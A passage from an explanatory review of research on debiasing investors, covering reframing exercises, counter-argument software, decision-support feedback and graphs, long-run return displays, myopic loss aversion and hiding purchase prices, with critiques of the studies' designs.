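2. Subtract to find the years left out: 10 − 3 = 7.
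3. Describe those years by the same standard: "The fund beat the market in seven of the last ten years."
4. Read both sentences together, and only then decide whether to buy.

The third step needs to keep the same standard. A fund can make money and still do worse than the market, so "The fund made money in seven of the last ten years" is not an equivalent rewrite. Software could check that the two counts add up to ten and that both sentences mention the market.

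A simple model shows what the rewriting can achieve. Suppose again that investors rate the fund at 68 out of 100 after the positive sentence and 48 after the negative one. After reading both, each investor gives weight *w* to the description she saw first and 1 − *w* to the one she wrote. The remaining gap is then

G(after) = (2*w* − 1) × G(before)

If she gives the two descriptions equal weight, *w* is a half and the gap disappears. If the original description keeps two thirds of the weight, people who started with the positive sentence give 61 and the others give 55, so about a third of the gap remains. If she is so struck by her own version that she gives it more weight than the original, *w* falls below a half and the gap reverses, which means she has overcorrected.

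People who see two descriptions of the same choice do not always weigh them equally. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that people seldom merge the two into one and instead feel pulled back and forth, which they compare to seeing a drawing of a cube face first one way and then the other. The experiments Woodhead reviews had mixed results. Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein found in 1999 that showing people two versions of a drug decision reduced the framing effect. McKee found in 2001 that people who saw both survival and death figures for cancer treatments still showed a framing effect in one format.

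Investors also can't learn from the rewriting whether the fund is any good. Someone who has read both sentences may be consistent and still chase returns.

### When the computer writes the opposing case

People can also consider the opposite to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to ignore the rest. An investor who is sure that a share will rise may read only the favourable reports, which leaves her without the material she would need to write the case against her own view.

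Hsieh-Hong Huang and colleagues studied computer-supplied counter-arguments in papers from 2010 to 2012. Huang, Parolia and Shih (2010), in *How to Better Reduce Confirmation Bias?*, note that earlier research had shown that evidence against a person's preferred belief reduces the bias. They divided counter-arguments into two types and proposed that stock investors need different types in different situations. Hsu, Huang and Linden (2011), in *Computer-mediated Counter-Arguments and Individual Learning*, applied the idea to learning.

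Having the system write the opposing case saves people effort and helps those who cannot think of one themselves. It may also give investors facts they did not have, which educates them as well as debiasing them. The system needs each investor's view as input before it can write the opposing case. It does not need this for a framed description, because the opposite of "three failures in ten" is "seven successes in ten" for every reader.

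The investor also has to trust whoever chose the arguments. A broker that earns commission on each trade has a reason to present a weak case against trading, just as an online shop has a reason to bias its recommendations.

A system can mislead people without stating anything false if it makes the two sides look more equal than they are. Suppose ten independent reports discuss a share, eight favourable and two unfavourable. An investor who has read four favourable ones would learn something from the two unfavourable ones. But if the system keeps producing objections until there are as many objections as arguments in favour, a strong case for buying will look evenly balanced. This would count as a success in a study that measured only how much contrary evidence people read or how far their confidence fell, so it is better to measure whether their decisions improve.

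### The cost in time and effort

Prompts take longer than warnings, and Isler and Yilmaz provide good figures on the time required. The table compares several of their conditions with a control group that went straight to the five problems. The benefit is the improvement in score, in standard deviations, over their two control groups combined.

| Task | Benefit | Median time for whole study | Started but did not finish |
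|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 458 seconds | 1 of 203 |
| Explain each answer in writing | 0.19 | 760 seconds | 12 of 221 |
| Wait at least 20 seconds before each answer | 0.02 | 500 seconds | 3 of 204 |
| Describe a time when careful reasoning helped | 0.06 (not significant) | 825 seconds | 96 of 297 |
| Learn about three biases, with practice and feedback | 0.58 | 800 seconds | 5 of 209 |

Explaining each answer added about a minute per problem and helped slightly. Isler and Yilmaz had also found a benefit in an earlier online experiment, so this result has been repeated, although on reasoning problems rather than framing problems. Making people wait did not help, which is a reason not to rely on a countdown before the "buy" button.

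The training took about as long as the explanations and helped roughly three times as much. It might also take less time over many decisions, because people do it only once. However, the researchers tested its effect only straight afterwards and on very similar problems, and training often transfers poorly to other tasks.

Nearly a third of the participants who had to describe a time they had reasoned well did not finish. Such high dropout is a problem for a business, and it can also make a prompt look more effective than it is, because the people who remain may be more patient and careful. A fair test would compare everyone who started.

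It is reasonable to ask someone to write for a minute before choosing a pension fund they may hold for thirty years, but too much to ask of a shopper buying minced beef. For simple frames, reading a two-sided label such as "75% lean, 25% fat" takes less effort anyway. Asking people to write the second description themselves is worthwhile only if they think about it more than they would when reading it. An experiment could test this by giving one group the second description and asking another to write it.

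## Feedback and graphs in an investment decision aid

Writing out a second description takes time, and some investors can't do it. Software can help by graphing the possible outcomes or giving investors feedback on their earlier decisions. In *Debiasing investors with decision support systems*, Bhandari, Hassanein and Deaves (2008) tested whether such aids reduce bias.

The experiment began as Gokul Bhandari's doctoral thesis at McMaster University. In *Incorporating cognitive support in investment DSS*, Bhandari (2005) gave 119 people six investment tasks involving framing, representativeness or ambiguity, with feedback and graphs as aids. A large majority showed the biases, and the aids significantly improved how most people divided their money between investments. Bhandari and colleagues also found that the aids helped more where bias was more likely.

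### Resemblance, unknown odds and equal shares

Representativeness is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. An investor may decide that a share has entered a rising trend because its recent prices look like one, or that all software companies are thriving because one is. People who judge by resemblance often neglect the base rate, which is how common something is in general.

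Bhandari and Hassanein (2004), in *A Cognitive DSS for Investment Decision Making*, give the example of a website that has correctly classified shares as good or bad investments 80% of the time. The economy is now weak, and only 10% of companies are good investments. Many people would put the chance that a recommended company is good at 80%. The actual chance is much lower, as counting 100 companies shows.

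| | Good investments | Bad investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website recommends | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| The website does not recommend | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 26 recommended companies are good, or 31%. The intuitive answer of 80% would be correct if half of all companies were good, so it is accurate in ordinary times but too high in a slump. Bhandari and Hassanein proposed showing investors a grid of 100 cells, with 90 grey cells for the bad companies and 10 white ones for the good. The grid makes it easy to see that a small share of the grey cells can outnumber most of the white ones. However, the software needs the base rate to draw the grid, and investors seldom know what share of companies will turn out to be good investments.

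Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In the standard example, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people who can win a prize by drawing a red ball choose the first urn, and they choose it again if the prize is for a black ball. No belief about the second urn justifies both choices, because red and black can't both make up less than half of its balls.

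Bhandari and Hassanein argue that ambiguity affects decisions in ways similar to a bias, though they don't consider it a bias in itself. Investors who don't know how risky their shares are may keep them, or use a rule of thumb such as the diversification heuristic. This heuristic, also called the 1/*n* rule, is to divide money equally between the *n* options on offer. With five funds, a saver puts 20% in each, so whoever chooses the funds on offer also determines how much risk she takes. She ends up with 80% of her money in shares if four of the funds hold shares and one holds bonds, but 20% if it is the other way round.

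Dividing money equally among the funds on offer is sensible when the funds are similar and the investor has no idea which will do best. It is a mistake when she wants a particular level of risk and doesn't notice that an equal split has given her a different one. A simple graph of her total holdings in shares and bonds would show her this.

### How a graph can remove a frame

In this invented example, a saver has to divide her money between a safe fund and a risky one for a year after reading one of two descriptions.

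| Description | Starting balance | All in the safe fund | All in the risky fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | $9,000 | She gains $1,500 | Even chance of gaining $3,000 or nothing |
| Losses | $12,000 | She loses $1,500 | Even chance of losing $3,000 or nothing |

Both descriptions lead to the same final balances. The safe fund leaves her with $10,500, and the risky one leaves her with either $12,000 or $9,000. If she puts a share *s* of her money in the risky fund, her final balance is

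$10,500 + $1,500 × *s* in a good year, or $10,500 − $1,500 × *s* in a bad one.

Prospect theory predicts that she will choose more of the safe fund if she reads about gains, because the description moves her reference point. A bar chart of the final balances would be the same for both descriptions, with one bar at $10,500 for the safe fund and bars at $12,000 and $9,000 for the risky one. She doesn't have to see both descriptions or do any subtraction.

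A chart of *changes* in her balance would not remove the frame, because all the bars would point up from zero under one description and down under the other. The designer should therefore plot final balances, though even that chart may not remove the frame completely. A saver who already thinks of the $12,000 as hers can still see $10,500 as a loss, and a line marking her starting balance would make this more likely.

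However, in a doctoral dissertation, Jonaityte found that inaccurate graphs worsened people's financial judgements even when the accompanying text was accurate, although financial literacy gave some protection. Readers who trust a graph over the text will benefit when the graph is good, but a broker could exploit the same trust to make a sale.

### Did the aids cause the improvement?

Bhandari's abstract gives only overall results. It omits the wording of the tasks, which answers counted as biased and which aid went with each task, and it doesn't mention a control group. It also omits the number of people who changed their answers, so "most subjects" could mean 60 people or 110.

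The abstract reports improvement "for most subjects", which suggests that Bhandari compared each person's answers before and after the aid. This design keeps differences between people from blurring the result. But without a control group that answers twice with no aid, it can make a useless aid look effective.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people always give the biased answer and the other 40 have no firm view and toss a coin each time. On the first attempt, 80 people give the biased answer. They all then see a useless graph and answer again. Of the 80, 10 now give the unbiased answer because their coins landed differently. Another 10 people switch the other way, so 80 are still biased. A researcher who counts only improvements among the people who were initially biased will wrongly conclude that the graph helped one in eight of them.

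The same problem affects the finding that aids helped more where bias was more likely. When more people are biased on a task, more of them can improve, whether by chance or because of the aid. Even an aid that works equally well on every task would produce this pattern. If it corrects half of all biased answers, it removes 40 percentage points of bias from a task where 80% of people are biased, but only 10 points from one where 20% are. The finding can still help a designer decide where to put an aid, but it doesn't show that aids work better on stronger biases.

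People may also guess what the researcher wants. Someone who has just read that her answer was biased and then gets the same question again has good reason to change it, whether or not she understands why. This is more of a problem for feedback than for graphs, since graphs don't mark her answer as wrong. If the feedback includes the right answer, a correct second attempt may show only that she read it. A better test would give her a new task later without the aid, and Bhandari's abstract reports no such test.

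In 2009 the journal published *Corrigendum to “Debiasing investors with decision support systems”*. McMaster's record doesn't describe the correction. The correction may concern the order of the authors' names, because the library catalogue EconBiz lists Hassanein second and University of Windsor's *Gokul Bhandari CV* lists Deaves second. This is only a guess, and it could concern the results instead.

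The funding is less of a worry. *Business student finds decision-aids can lower impact of investment-related biases*, in McMaster Daily News, reports that the Canadian Securities Institute Research Foundation, a charity, awarded Bhandari a $25,000 scholarship based on the dissertation. The award therefore came after the results and is unlikely to have influenced them. The article also reports that even educated people with significant investment experience were biased, so the aids may help more than just beginners.

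The study provides some evidence that feedback and graphs can improve investment decisions, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement the aids caused.

### Showing people their own errors

Nathalie Balla's *Three Articles on a Decision Support System Providing Individual Error Pattern Feedback* (2024) provides better evidence on feedback, although its experiments weren't about investing. Participants estimated the populations of countries, the lengths of rivers and the heights of mountains. Each question came with a clue, such as a map with a scale. After 15 questions, the treatment group saw feedback for 30 seconds, while the control group saw a blank page with an invitation to take a break. Both groups then answered 15 new questions of the same kinds. More accurate participants had a better chance of winning a prize.

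The feedback listed each person's answers beside the correct ones. It also gave her mean percentage error, which is the average of

100 × (estimate − correct answer) / correct answer

A mean error of +50% means that her estimates were 50% too high on average, so she could correct a new one by dividing it by 1.5. For example, a guess of 600 km for the length of a river would become 400 km. Positive and negative errors can cancel out in this average, so Balla measured accuracy by averaging the errors without their signs.

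The table shows the results for the first 74 participants. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction.

| Change in the second set of questions | Feedback (34 people) | Blank page (40 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error moved in the right direction | 91% | 65% | .007 |
| Mean error improved most in the category where it had been largest | 76% | 50% | .017 |
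| Accuracy improved | 68% | 50% | .097 |
| Accuracy improved most in the category where it had been worst | 59% | 48% | .23 |

The control group shows why Bhandari's results are hard to interpret. Balla expected about half of this group to move in the right direction by chance, but 65% did so after looking at a blank page. People whose first estimates were unusually high or low tend to be less extreme the next time (regression to the mean). Without a control group, Balla might have credited the feedback with raising the figure from 50% to 91%. Compared with the control group, the estimated effect of feedback is 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9 to 44.

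The feedback clearly changed people's estimates, but the evidence that it made them more accurate is weaker. In the feedback group, 31 people moved in the right direction but only 23 became more accurate, so at least 8 moved the right way without improving. Some of them may have overcorrected, and others may have found the new questions harder.

For each answer, participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Balla analysed the ranges of 41 business students, who were probably part of the same sample. Before the feedback, 38 of them gave ranges that contained the right answer less than half the time. Among those who saw the feedback, 70% widened their ranges afterwards, compared with 57% of the control group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .45). Widening is an imperfect measure of success, because people could make their ranges too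 wide and become underconfident. A better measure would be whether the new ranges contained the right answer about 90% of the time.

Two further experiments were more encouraging. In one, with 97 students and the same kinds of question, the feedback group did better on all seven of Balla's measures, and four of the differences were significant at the 5% level. In the other, 61 participants answered questions about distances between cities, calories in food and the heights of buildings. The results supported the findings on estimates but not those on widening the ranges.

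Because the second set of questions was new, participants could not have improved by repeating answers they had just read. The improvement therefore carried over to unaided judgements, at least for a few minutes and for similar questions. Balla did not test whether it lasted for weeks or helped with a different kind of estimate.

The type of feedback probably matters too. Balla cites several studies in which giving people the right answers did little to improve their later judgements, whereas feedback on their own performance helped. In a 2000 experiment by Paul Goodwin, forecasters who could revise their forecasts after seeing statistical information did not become more accurate, but those who had to give a reason for each change did best. An investment program might therefore work better if it combined feedback with a prompt.

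### Feedback or automatic correction?

If software can calculate a person's average error, it can also correct her next estimate without asking her. Balla describes research by Sebastian Blanc and Thomas Setzer on cash-flow forecasts by more than a hundred experts at a multinational company. Automatic correction made the forecasts more accurate overall. But, like a warning that even unbiased people obey, it also changed some forecasts that were already good. The largest corrections produced both the biggest improvements and the biggest new errors.

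Balla hoped that people who knew their own errors would use this feedback more selectively. For instance, a mountaineer might ignore it when estimating a mountain's height but use it for rivers. To test this, Balla calculated what would have happened if software had divided each control participant's later estimates by one plus that participant's earlier mean error, as a decimal.

| Method | Share of people who became more accurate |
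|---|---|
| Neither feedback nor correction | 50% |
| Automatic correction | 57.5% |
| Feedback | 67.6% |

The difference between feedback and automatic correction was not significant (p = .26). Feedback reduced the average error in people's worst category by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for automatic correction, but this difference was only weakly significant (p = .09).

The comparison was also unfair to the software, which used a single average while the participants saw all their errors. Suppose someone underestimates 14 rivers by 20% each and overestimates one by 500%. Her mean error is about +15%, so the software will reduce her future estimates, and one that was 20% too low will become 30% too low. She could avoid this by noticing the one huge mistake in her list of errors.

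In the experiment with 97 students, Balla also tested a correction that used a separate average for each category. It did much better than the simple correction, but not as well as people with feedback. A correction that gave less weight to extreme errors might come closer to their performance. The experiments therefore don't settle whether feedback can compete with a good correction, only that it can compete with a crude one.

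Whether feedback or automatic correction is better probably depends on what the person knows. Feedback makes sense when she has relevant knowledge that the software lacks, such as news of a big order that hasn't reached the accounts. Automatic correction makes sense when she makes the same error everywhere or is unlikely to act on feedback. Blanc and Setzer proposed a compromise in which the software shows the expert a corrected forecast, explains her likely bias, and lets her accept or overwrite the forecast.

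Both methods would be harder to use with investments than with rivers, because the outcome of an investment depends so much on luck. Suppose an investor's forecasts of yearly returns are 5 percentage points too optimistic on average, and individual errors typically vary by 30 points around that average. She would need about 144 independent forecasts before her average error was twice its standard error. Forecasting 144 shares in one year wouldn't be enough, because a market crash would make nearly all the forecasts too high. Feedback on base rates or on how she spreads her money doesn't have this problem, since the software can check her reasoning without waiting for market returns.

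### Software that looks for bias

Bhandari and Hassanein wanted to go further and build a system that would detect an investor's biases as she traded. In their 2004 design, it would work as follows:

1. The investor enters the trade she wants to make, her reasons, her confidence in each reason and the websites she consulted.
2. One program compares the trade with the share's price history and her past decisions. If she wants to sell a rising share because she has a feeling that it will soon drop, for example, the program reports a possible disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners too early and keep losers too long.
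3. Another program estimates how the websites may have influenced her by analysing the emotional tone of their text.
4. A third program regularly gives her general knowledge questions to check whether she is overconfident.
5. The system combines the results and tells her about any likely bias before she makes her final decision.

The system could also use two programs, named "angel" and "devil", to give arguments for and against the investor's decision. Bhandari and Hassanein suggested using them to counter framing, because they could show both sides of a decision, such as its short-term and long-term returns.

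Bhandari and Hassanein (2012), in *An agent-based debiasing framework for investment decision-support systems*, developed the idea with software agents, which are programs that each do a particular job with some independence. They sorted biases into three groups and proposed remedies for each. Cognitive biases are errors in processing information, such as framing, while affective biases come from moods and emotions. Conative biases are fairly stable traits, such as overconfidence or a reluctance to change.

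The grouping is useful because it prompts the designer to identify the cause of an error before choosing a remedy. A chart of final balances may help an investor who has misread a description, but it will help little if the investor never looks at her account.

The 2012 paper illustrates the design with a detailed trading example, which shows how the system would work but not whether it helps investors. Bhandari's CV, which runs to 2024, lists no later experiment on the system. In 2004 the researchers called testing such a system "daunting".

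Detecting bias reliably would probably be the hardest part. An investor may sell a rising share because she needs a deposit for a house or because it has grown to half of her savings, and the trade will look the same to the software as a biased sale unless she explains. Suppose the disposition effect causes 10% of the sales the software examines, and it classifies 80% of both biased and unbiased sales correctly. As with the website that recommends shares, only 31% of its alerts will then be right. An investor who learns that most alerts are wrong may start to ignore them all.

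A trial would also need to separate the benefits of the alerts from those of the form. Goodwin's forecasters did better when they had to give reasons, so investors might improve just by typing their reasons into the first screen. The researchers could test this by giving one group the full system and another the same form without alerts. If both groups did equally well, a broker could leave out the bias detector and keep the form.

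## Changing what the investor sees: time horizon, uncertainty and purchase price

A brokerage website can influence its customers' decisions without identifying which of them are biased. Its designers choose whether to show a fund's returns over one year or thirty, how to display the uncertainty in those returns, and whether to show what a customer paid for a share beside its current price. Investors may respond to these choices even when the underlying facts are the same.

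### A bet that looks better twice

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his MIT colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 for a correct guess and lose $100 for a wrong one. One colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. According to *Effect of uncertainty visualizations on myopic loss aversion and equity premium puzzle* (Wesslen, Karduni and colleagues, 2021), he refused the single bet because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain.

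Loss aversion can explain both answers. If a loss counts 2.5 times as much as an equal gain, and we ignore the curvature of prospect theory's value function, a single bet is worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25

so he refuses it. Two bets leave him $400 ahead a quarter of the time, $100 ahead half of the time and $200 behind a quarter of the time. If he judges them by their total, they are worth

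¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25

and he accepts. The coin hasn't changed, but a win on one toss now cancels a loss on the other before he feels it. Judged one at a time, the same two bets would be worth −50. Over 100 bets, his chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300.

Samuelson proved that the two answers are inconsistent if the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had won or lost so far. After 99 bets he would face one more, and he would refuse it. That would make the 99th bet the last, so he would refuse that one too, and so on back to the first. The proof does not show which answer he should change.

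Shares resemble a long series of such bets. If a fund's yearly returns are independent and average 6%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it loses money in about 38% of years. Its average return is negative over about 25% of five-year periods and only 5% of thirty-year periods. A loss-averse saver may therefore avoid the fund after seeing its yearly returns but buy it after seeing its thirty-year returns.

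Benartzi and Thaler named this combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation "myopic loss aversion" and used it to explain the equity premium puzzle. American shares have historically returned about 6 percentage points a year more than government bonds, and standard economic models can explain such a large gap only if people are implausibly afraid of risk. Benartzi and Thaler calculated that prospect theory could explain it if investors evaluated their portfolios about once a year.

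### Showing long-run returns

In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, Benartzi and Thaler (1999) tested whether a different display would change people's choices. Many people who had turned down a series of bets accepted it once they saw the distribution of total winnings. The researchers also showed workers bar charts of stock and bond returns over either single years or simulated thirty-year periods. Workers who saw the thirty-year returns put more of their retirement savings in stocks, by 19 to 41 percentage points depending on the comparison.

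How often people see their results may matter as well. *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (Thaler, Tversky and colleagues, 1997) describes an experiment in which the investors who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. When the researchers raised all the payoffs enough to eliminate losses, people accepted more risk, as loss aversion predicts.

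Looney and Hardin (2009), in *Decision Support for Retirement Portfolio Management*, built these ideas into a decision support system. They asked 159 members of retirement plans to manage a portfolio on an experimental website over a simulated thirty years, and varied three features of the site:

- **Information horizon:** whether the site described the chances and payoffs over a short period or a long one.
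- **Restrictiveness:** how often the site allowed people to change their portfolio.
- **Guidance:** whether the site suggested a relatively aggressive portfolio, much as a robo-adviser might.

People invested more cautiously when they saw payoffs over a short horizon than over a long one. Letting them decide less often or suggesting the aggressive portfolio could counteract this caution. A site that has to show recent returns could therefore still use either feature.

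The suggested portfolio probably works differently from the long horizon, because it gives people a number to follow. A cautious suggestion might have reduced the risk they took by just as much. In *Advice availability and gender differences in risky decision making*, Looney, Poston and Akbulut (2007) had already found that building advice into such a system made plan members take more risk. Women who received no advice took the least risk.

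A longer horizon does not always help. Looney and Hardin (2015), in *Multi-criteria Decision Support for Investment Decisions*, found that people were especially reluctant to choose investments with larger and likelier losses when the system used a long horizon, such as ten years. Displays that listed the outcomes of many repeated trials could also overwhelm people, who then relied on rules of thumb.

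### Drawing the uncertainty

Wesslen and colleagues tested which graph of long-run returns works best. They recruited 198 people online who owned shares, bonds or funds, and asked them to divide money between two unnamed assets for thirty years. The assets' returns came from historical data on American stocks and government bonds. The graphs showed average yearly returns over 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 years, and each person made a thirty-year investment choice for every period.

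Everyone began with bar charts that sorted 33 possible returns from worst to best. They put significantly more in stocks after seeing thirty-year returns than after seeing one-year returns, and the increase levelled off at periods of around 15 years. Each person then repeated the seven choices with one of eight displays:

| Display | What people saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | The 33 returns in order | High share in stocks |
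| Interval | Bands containing 66% and 95% of the returns | High share in stocks |
| Interval with a point | The same bands with the average marked | High share in stocks |
| Dot plot | One dot for each return | Lower share in stocks |
| Animation | One possible return at a time | Lower share in stocks |
| Animation with a strip | The same, over marks showing all the returns | Lower share in stocks |
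| Table | The 33 returns as numbers | Middling share, little affected by the period |
| Density curve | A smooth hill, tallest where returns were most common | About 60% in stocks whatever the period |

With the three best displays, people put about 60 to 65% in stocks after seeing one-year returns and more than 80% after seeing thirty-year returns. The researchers suspect these displays made the average easy to find. The animations drew attention to how much returns varied, and one participant reported, "I allocated everything to the one that changed the least". Only about 25 people saw each display, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

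With bar charts, the people who later saw the density curve put about 50% in stocks when shown one-year returns and 80% when shown thirty-year returns. With the curve, this gap disappeared. Judged by consistency, as in the framing experiments, the density curve was the best display, because the period shown no longer affected an investment that always lasted thirty years. Wesslen and colleagues rated it poorly because they treated putting everything in stocks as the optimal choice. They estimate that a 37-year-old with $50,000 would retire with around $450,000 after choosing as people did with the curve, compared with over $600,000 for the best displays.

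People may also have answered consistently because they were confused. If they couldn't tell from the curve which asset had the better average, they had little reason to change their answer when the period changed. So a smaller gap or a larger share in stocks isn't enough to show that a display helped.

### Real funds and realistic returns

In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) tested whether these effects hold outside a short laboratory session. In the summer of 2008 they gave 597 American adults $325 each to invest in four real index funds, which held American shares, foreign shares, bonds and very short-term debt. Participants could trade at any time, and after a year they received whatever their portfolio was worth.

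The researchers varied the information in four ways that should make losses less noticeable. The table shows the effect of each, in percentage points, on the share people initially put in stocks. The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

| Change in the information | Effect on share in stocks | Largest plausible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt people to view returns twice a year, not weekly | 0.0 | 3.6 |
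| Report the return of the whole portfolio, not of each fund | −1.7 | 2.0 |
| Graph past returns over five years, not one | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| Let people graph past returns for any mix of funds | 0.5 | 4.2 |

None of the changes significantly increased risk-taking, and the confidence intervals rule out effects close to the size of the earlier ones. No effect emerged by the middle or end of the year either. The changes also had no significant effect on the 47% of people who seemed especially loss averse because they had refused an even chance of winning $8 or losing $5.

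The five-year graphs raised investment in American shares by 4.2 points but lowered investment in foreign shares by 6.2 points. Beshears and colleagues think people noticed the tallest bars. The best return on foreign shares was twice the best American return in the one-year graph, but only 1.2 times as high in the five-year graph. Prospect theory, applied to the same returns, predicted that the five-year graph would make both kinds of share relatively more attractive, which conflicts with the fall in foreign investment.

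A five-year horizon is a much weaker treatment than the thirty-year one Benartzi and Thaler used. For the example fund that averages 6%, moving from one year to five reduces the chance of a loss from 38% to 25%, while moving to thirty reduces it to 5%. But Beshears and colleagues had a good reason to stop at five, since ordinary investors find simulated thirty-year returns hard to understand. Showing people any graph of past returns raised the share they put in stocks by 9 to 11 percentage points compared with showing none, so seeing a graph mattered much more than the period it covered.

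Their second experiment looked at how often people see results. It began with a bet that Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters introduced in 1997, which makes a 250% profit a third of the time and otherwise loses the whole stake. In the standard version, people either bet and see the result every round, or set their bets for three rounds at a time and see the results together. Grouping the rounds in threes increased the proportion of their money that people bet by an average of 15.8 percentage points. The effect disappeared when Beshears and colleagues reduced the possible returns to +25% and −10%, which are more like those of real shares, and also when people had to wait weeks for the results.

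Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, challenged this conclusion with a much larger experiment on 2,245 students. People who decided in blocks of three invested more in all six versions of the experiment. The difference was 12 points in the most realistic version, which had 30 rounds, returns of +25% or −10%, and reinvested winnings.

Sample size probably explains much of the disagreement over the bet. When Beshears and colleagues reduced the returns, they had about 80 people in each group, so they had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Schwaiger and colleagues found in the matching version.

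The larger experiment does not contradict the year-long one, though, because they changed different things. Students who decided in blocks of three were committed to each decision for three rounds, but their screens still listed the result of every round separately. Their behaviour is evidence for making people decide less often, as Looney and Hardin's restrictive website did, but not for hiding short-term returns. In the year-long study everyone could trade whenever they liked, and looking less often made no visible difference. Professional traders may also be myopic. According to Schwaiger and colleagues, *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Larson, List and Metcalfe, 2016) found such behaviour in traders' daily work.

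Being able to reinvest winnings can also change how much risk people take over time. In three experiments reported in *Beyond Myopia* (Hardin and Looney, 2020), people took more and more risk over the rounds when they couldn't reinvest, but their risk-taking stayed stable or fell when they could. Novices kept a stable portfolio in these simulations, but real members of retirement plans moved towards the safe asset as retirement approached. A designer who measured only the average share in stocks would count this move as excessive caution, although it could be a sensible plan.

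### Hiding the purchase price

Bhandari and Hassanein wanted their software to detect the disposition effect, in which investors sell winners more readily than losers. Researchers usually measure it as

disposition effect = PGR − PLR

where PGR is the proportion of gains realised (the share of opportunities to sell at a gain that the investor takes) and PLR is the same proportion for losses. If she sells on 30% of the occasions when a share is above its purchase price and on 20% of the occasions when it is below, her disposition effect is 10 percentage points.

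One explanation is that investors use the purchase price as a reference point, avoiding risk when they have a gain and taking risks when they have a loss. Another is that they enjoy selling at a profit, and a third is that they wrongly expect prices to reverse. The first two explanations, and to some extent the third, imply that investors should pay less attention to gains and losses if the screen makes the purchase price less prominent.

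Frydman and Rangel (2014), in *Debiasing the disposition effect by reducing the saliency of information*, tested this on 58 people at Caltech, who traded three imaginary shares for real money. The trading program showed 33 of them the purchase price of each share they owned. The other 25 saw only the current price and had to remember what they had paid.

The researchers designed the market so that selling winners was usually a mistake. Each share was in either a good state, with a 70% chance of rising at each price change, or a bad state, with a 30% chance. Shares had an 80% chance of staying in the same state from one change to the next. A share that rose on its first change therefore had about a 55% chance of rising on its next. Traders knew these rules but not which state each share was in. Their best strategy was generally to keep recent winners and sell recent losers, and a trader who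 followed it perfectly would have had a disposition effect of −55%.

| Traders | Disposition effect | Distance from the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the purchase price | 6.8% | 61.8 points |
| Did not see it | −9.0% | 46.0 points |
| Followed the best strategy | −55% | 0 |

Frydman and Rangel report that hiding the purchase price reduced the disposition effect by 25%. This appears to be the 15.8-point improvement as a share of the original 61.8-point error, about three quarters of which remained. Measured against zero, the disposition effect changed sign, which shows how much the size of a debiasing effect can depend on the standard used.

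Hiding the purchase price seems to have made people less distracted by past gains, but no better at forecasting. Their influence on decisions to sell fell by more than half, while the influence of a share's expected price change did not rise significantly.

Frydman and Wang (2020), in *The Impact of Salience on Investor Behavior*, studied real accounts at a Chinese brokerage that made the purchase price more prominent without changing the information investors had. By comparing how affected and unaffected trading changed over time, they estimated that the new display increased the disposition effect by 17%. The increase varied a good deal between investors.

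The two results support each other, since removing the price in the laboratory reduced the effect and emphasising it at the brokerage increased it. But we can't tell from the brokerage study how much hiding the price would help real customers, who can look it up in their records or judge a share against some other price, such as its recent peak. Some also need the purchase price to work out their tax. Frydman and Rangel therefore consider their remedy best suited to tax-free retirement accounts. In a taxable account, a brokerage could move the purchase price from the main trading screen to a page about tax.

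### Is a long-run display just another frame?

Frydman and Rangel could tell whether traders had improved because their market had a best strategy. Studies of long-run displays have no best strategy to compare investors' choices with. Charts of one-year and thirty-year returns are both accurate, so a designer who replaces the first with the second may just be replacing a frame that discourages risk with one that encourages it.

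The usual long-run charts also make one kind of uncertainty look smaller than it is. They show average annual returns, which cluster more tightly over longer periods, while final balances spread out. Annual returns of 2% and 10% look fairly close together on a chart, but over thirty years $10,000 grows to about $18,000 at 2% and $174,000 at 10%. Savers may therefore conclude that time removes most of the risk if they see only the rates, or that it adds risk if they see the balances.

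The best argument for long-run displays is that people make mistakes without them. Klos, Weber and Weber (2005), in *Investment decisions and time horizon*, asked business students to judge the results of bets played once, 5 times or 50 times. The students realised that the spread of outcomes grows with repetition, but they overestimated the chance of an overall loss. A display that gives the right probability corrects this error. The correction counts as debiasing under Soll and colleagues' definition because the students could have calculated the probability themselves.

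The correction is only partial if the display leaves out the size of possible losses. The students' ratings of risk depended mostly on how likely they thought a loss was and hardly on the spread of outcomes. A chart that emphasises how rare losses are would therefore lower their ratings considerably, even if they could not afford the losses that remained.

### How to tell whether the investor is better off

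Economic theory offers one standard. In 1969 Robert Merton showed that, if returns are independent from year to year and a person's attitude to proportional gains and losses doesn't change as she gets richer, the best share of her money to hold in stocks is

share in stocks = (average return on stocks − safe return) / (γ × variance of stock returns)

where γ measures her aversion to risk. The formula doesn't include the number of years she will invest for, so the horizon shown on the screen should not matter either. With an extra return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, it gives 0.06 / (γ × 0.04), or 1.5/γ. If γ is 1.5 she should put everything in stocks, but if γ is 3 she should put in only half.

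Someone with a γ of 3, which is not extreme, would give up about 6% of her wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing a fifth of it. Putting everything in stocks maximises the average return, as Wesslen and colleagues assumed, but it is the best choice only for people who don't mind risk much. A display that raises everyone's share in stocks from 60% to 80% will bring some people closer to their best share and push others past it.

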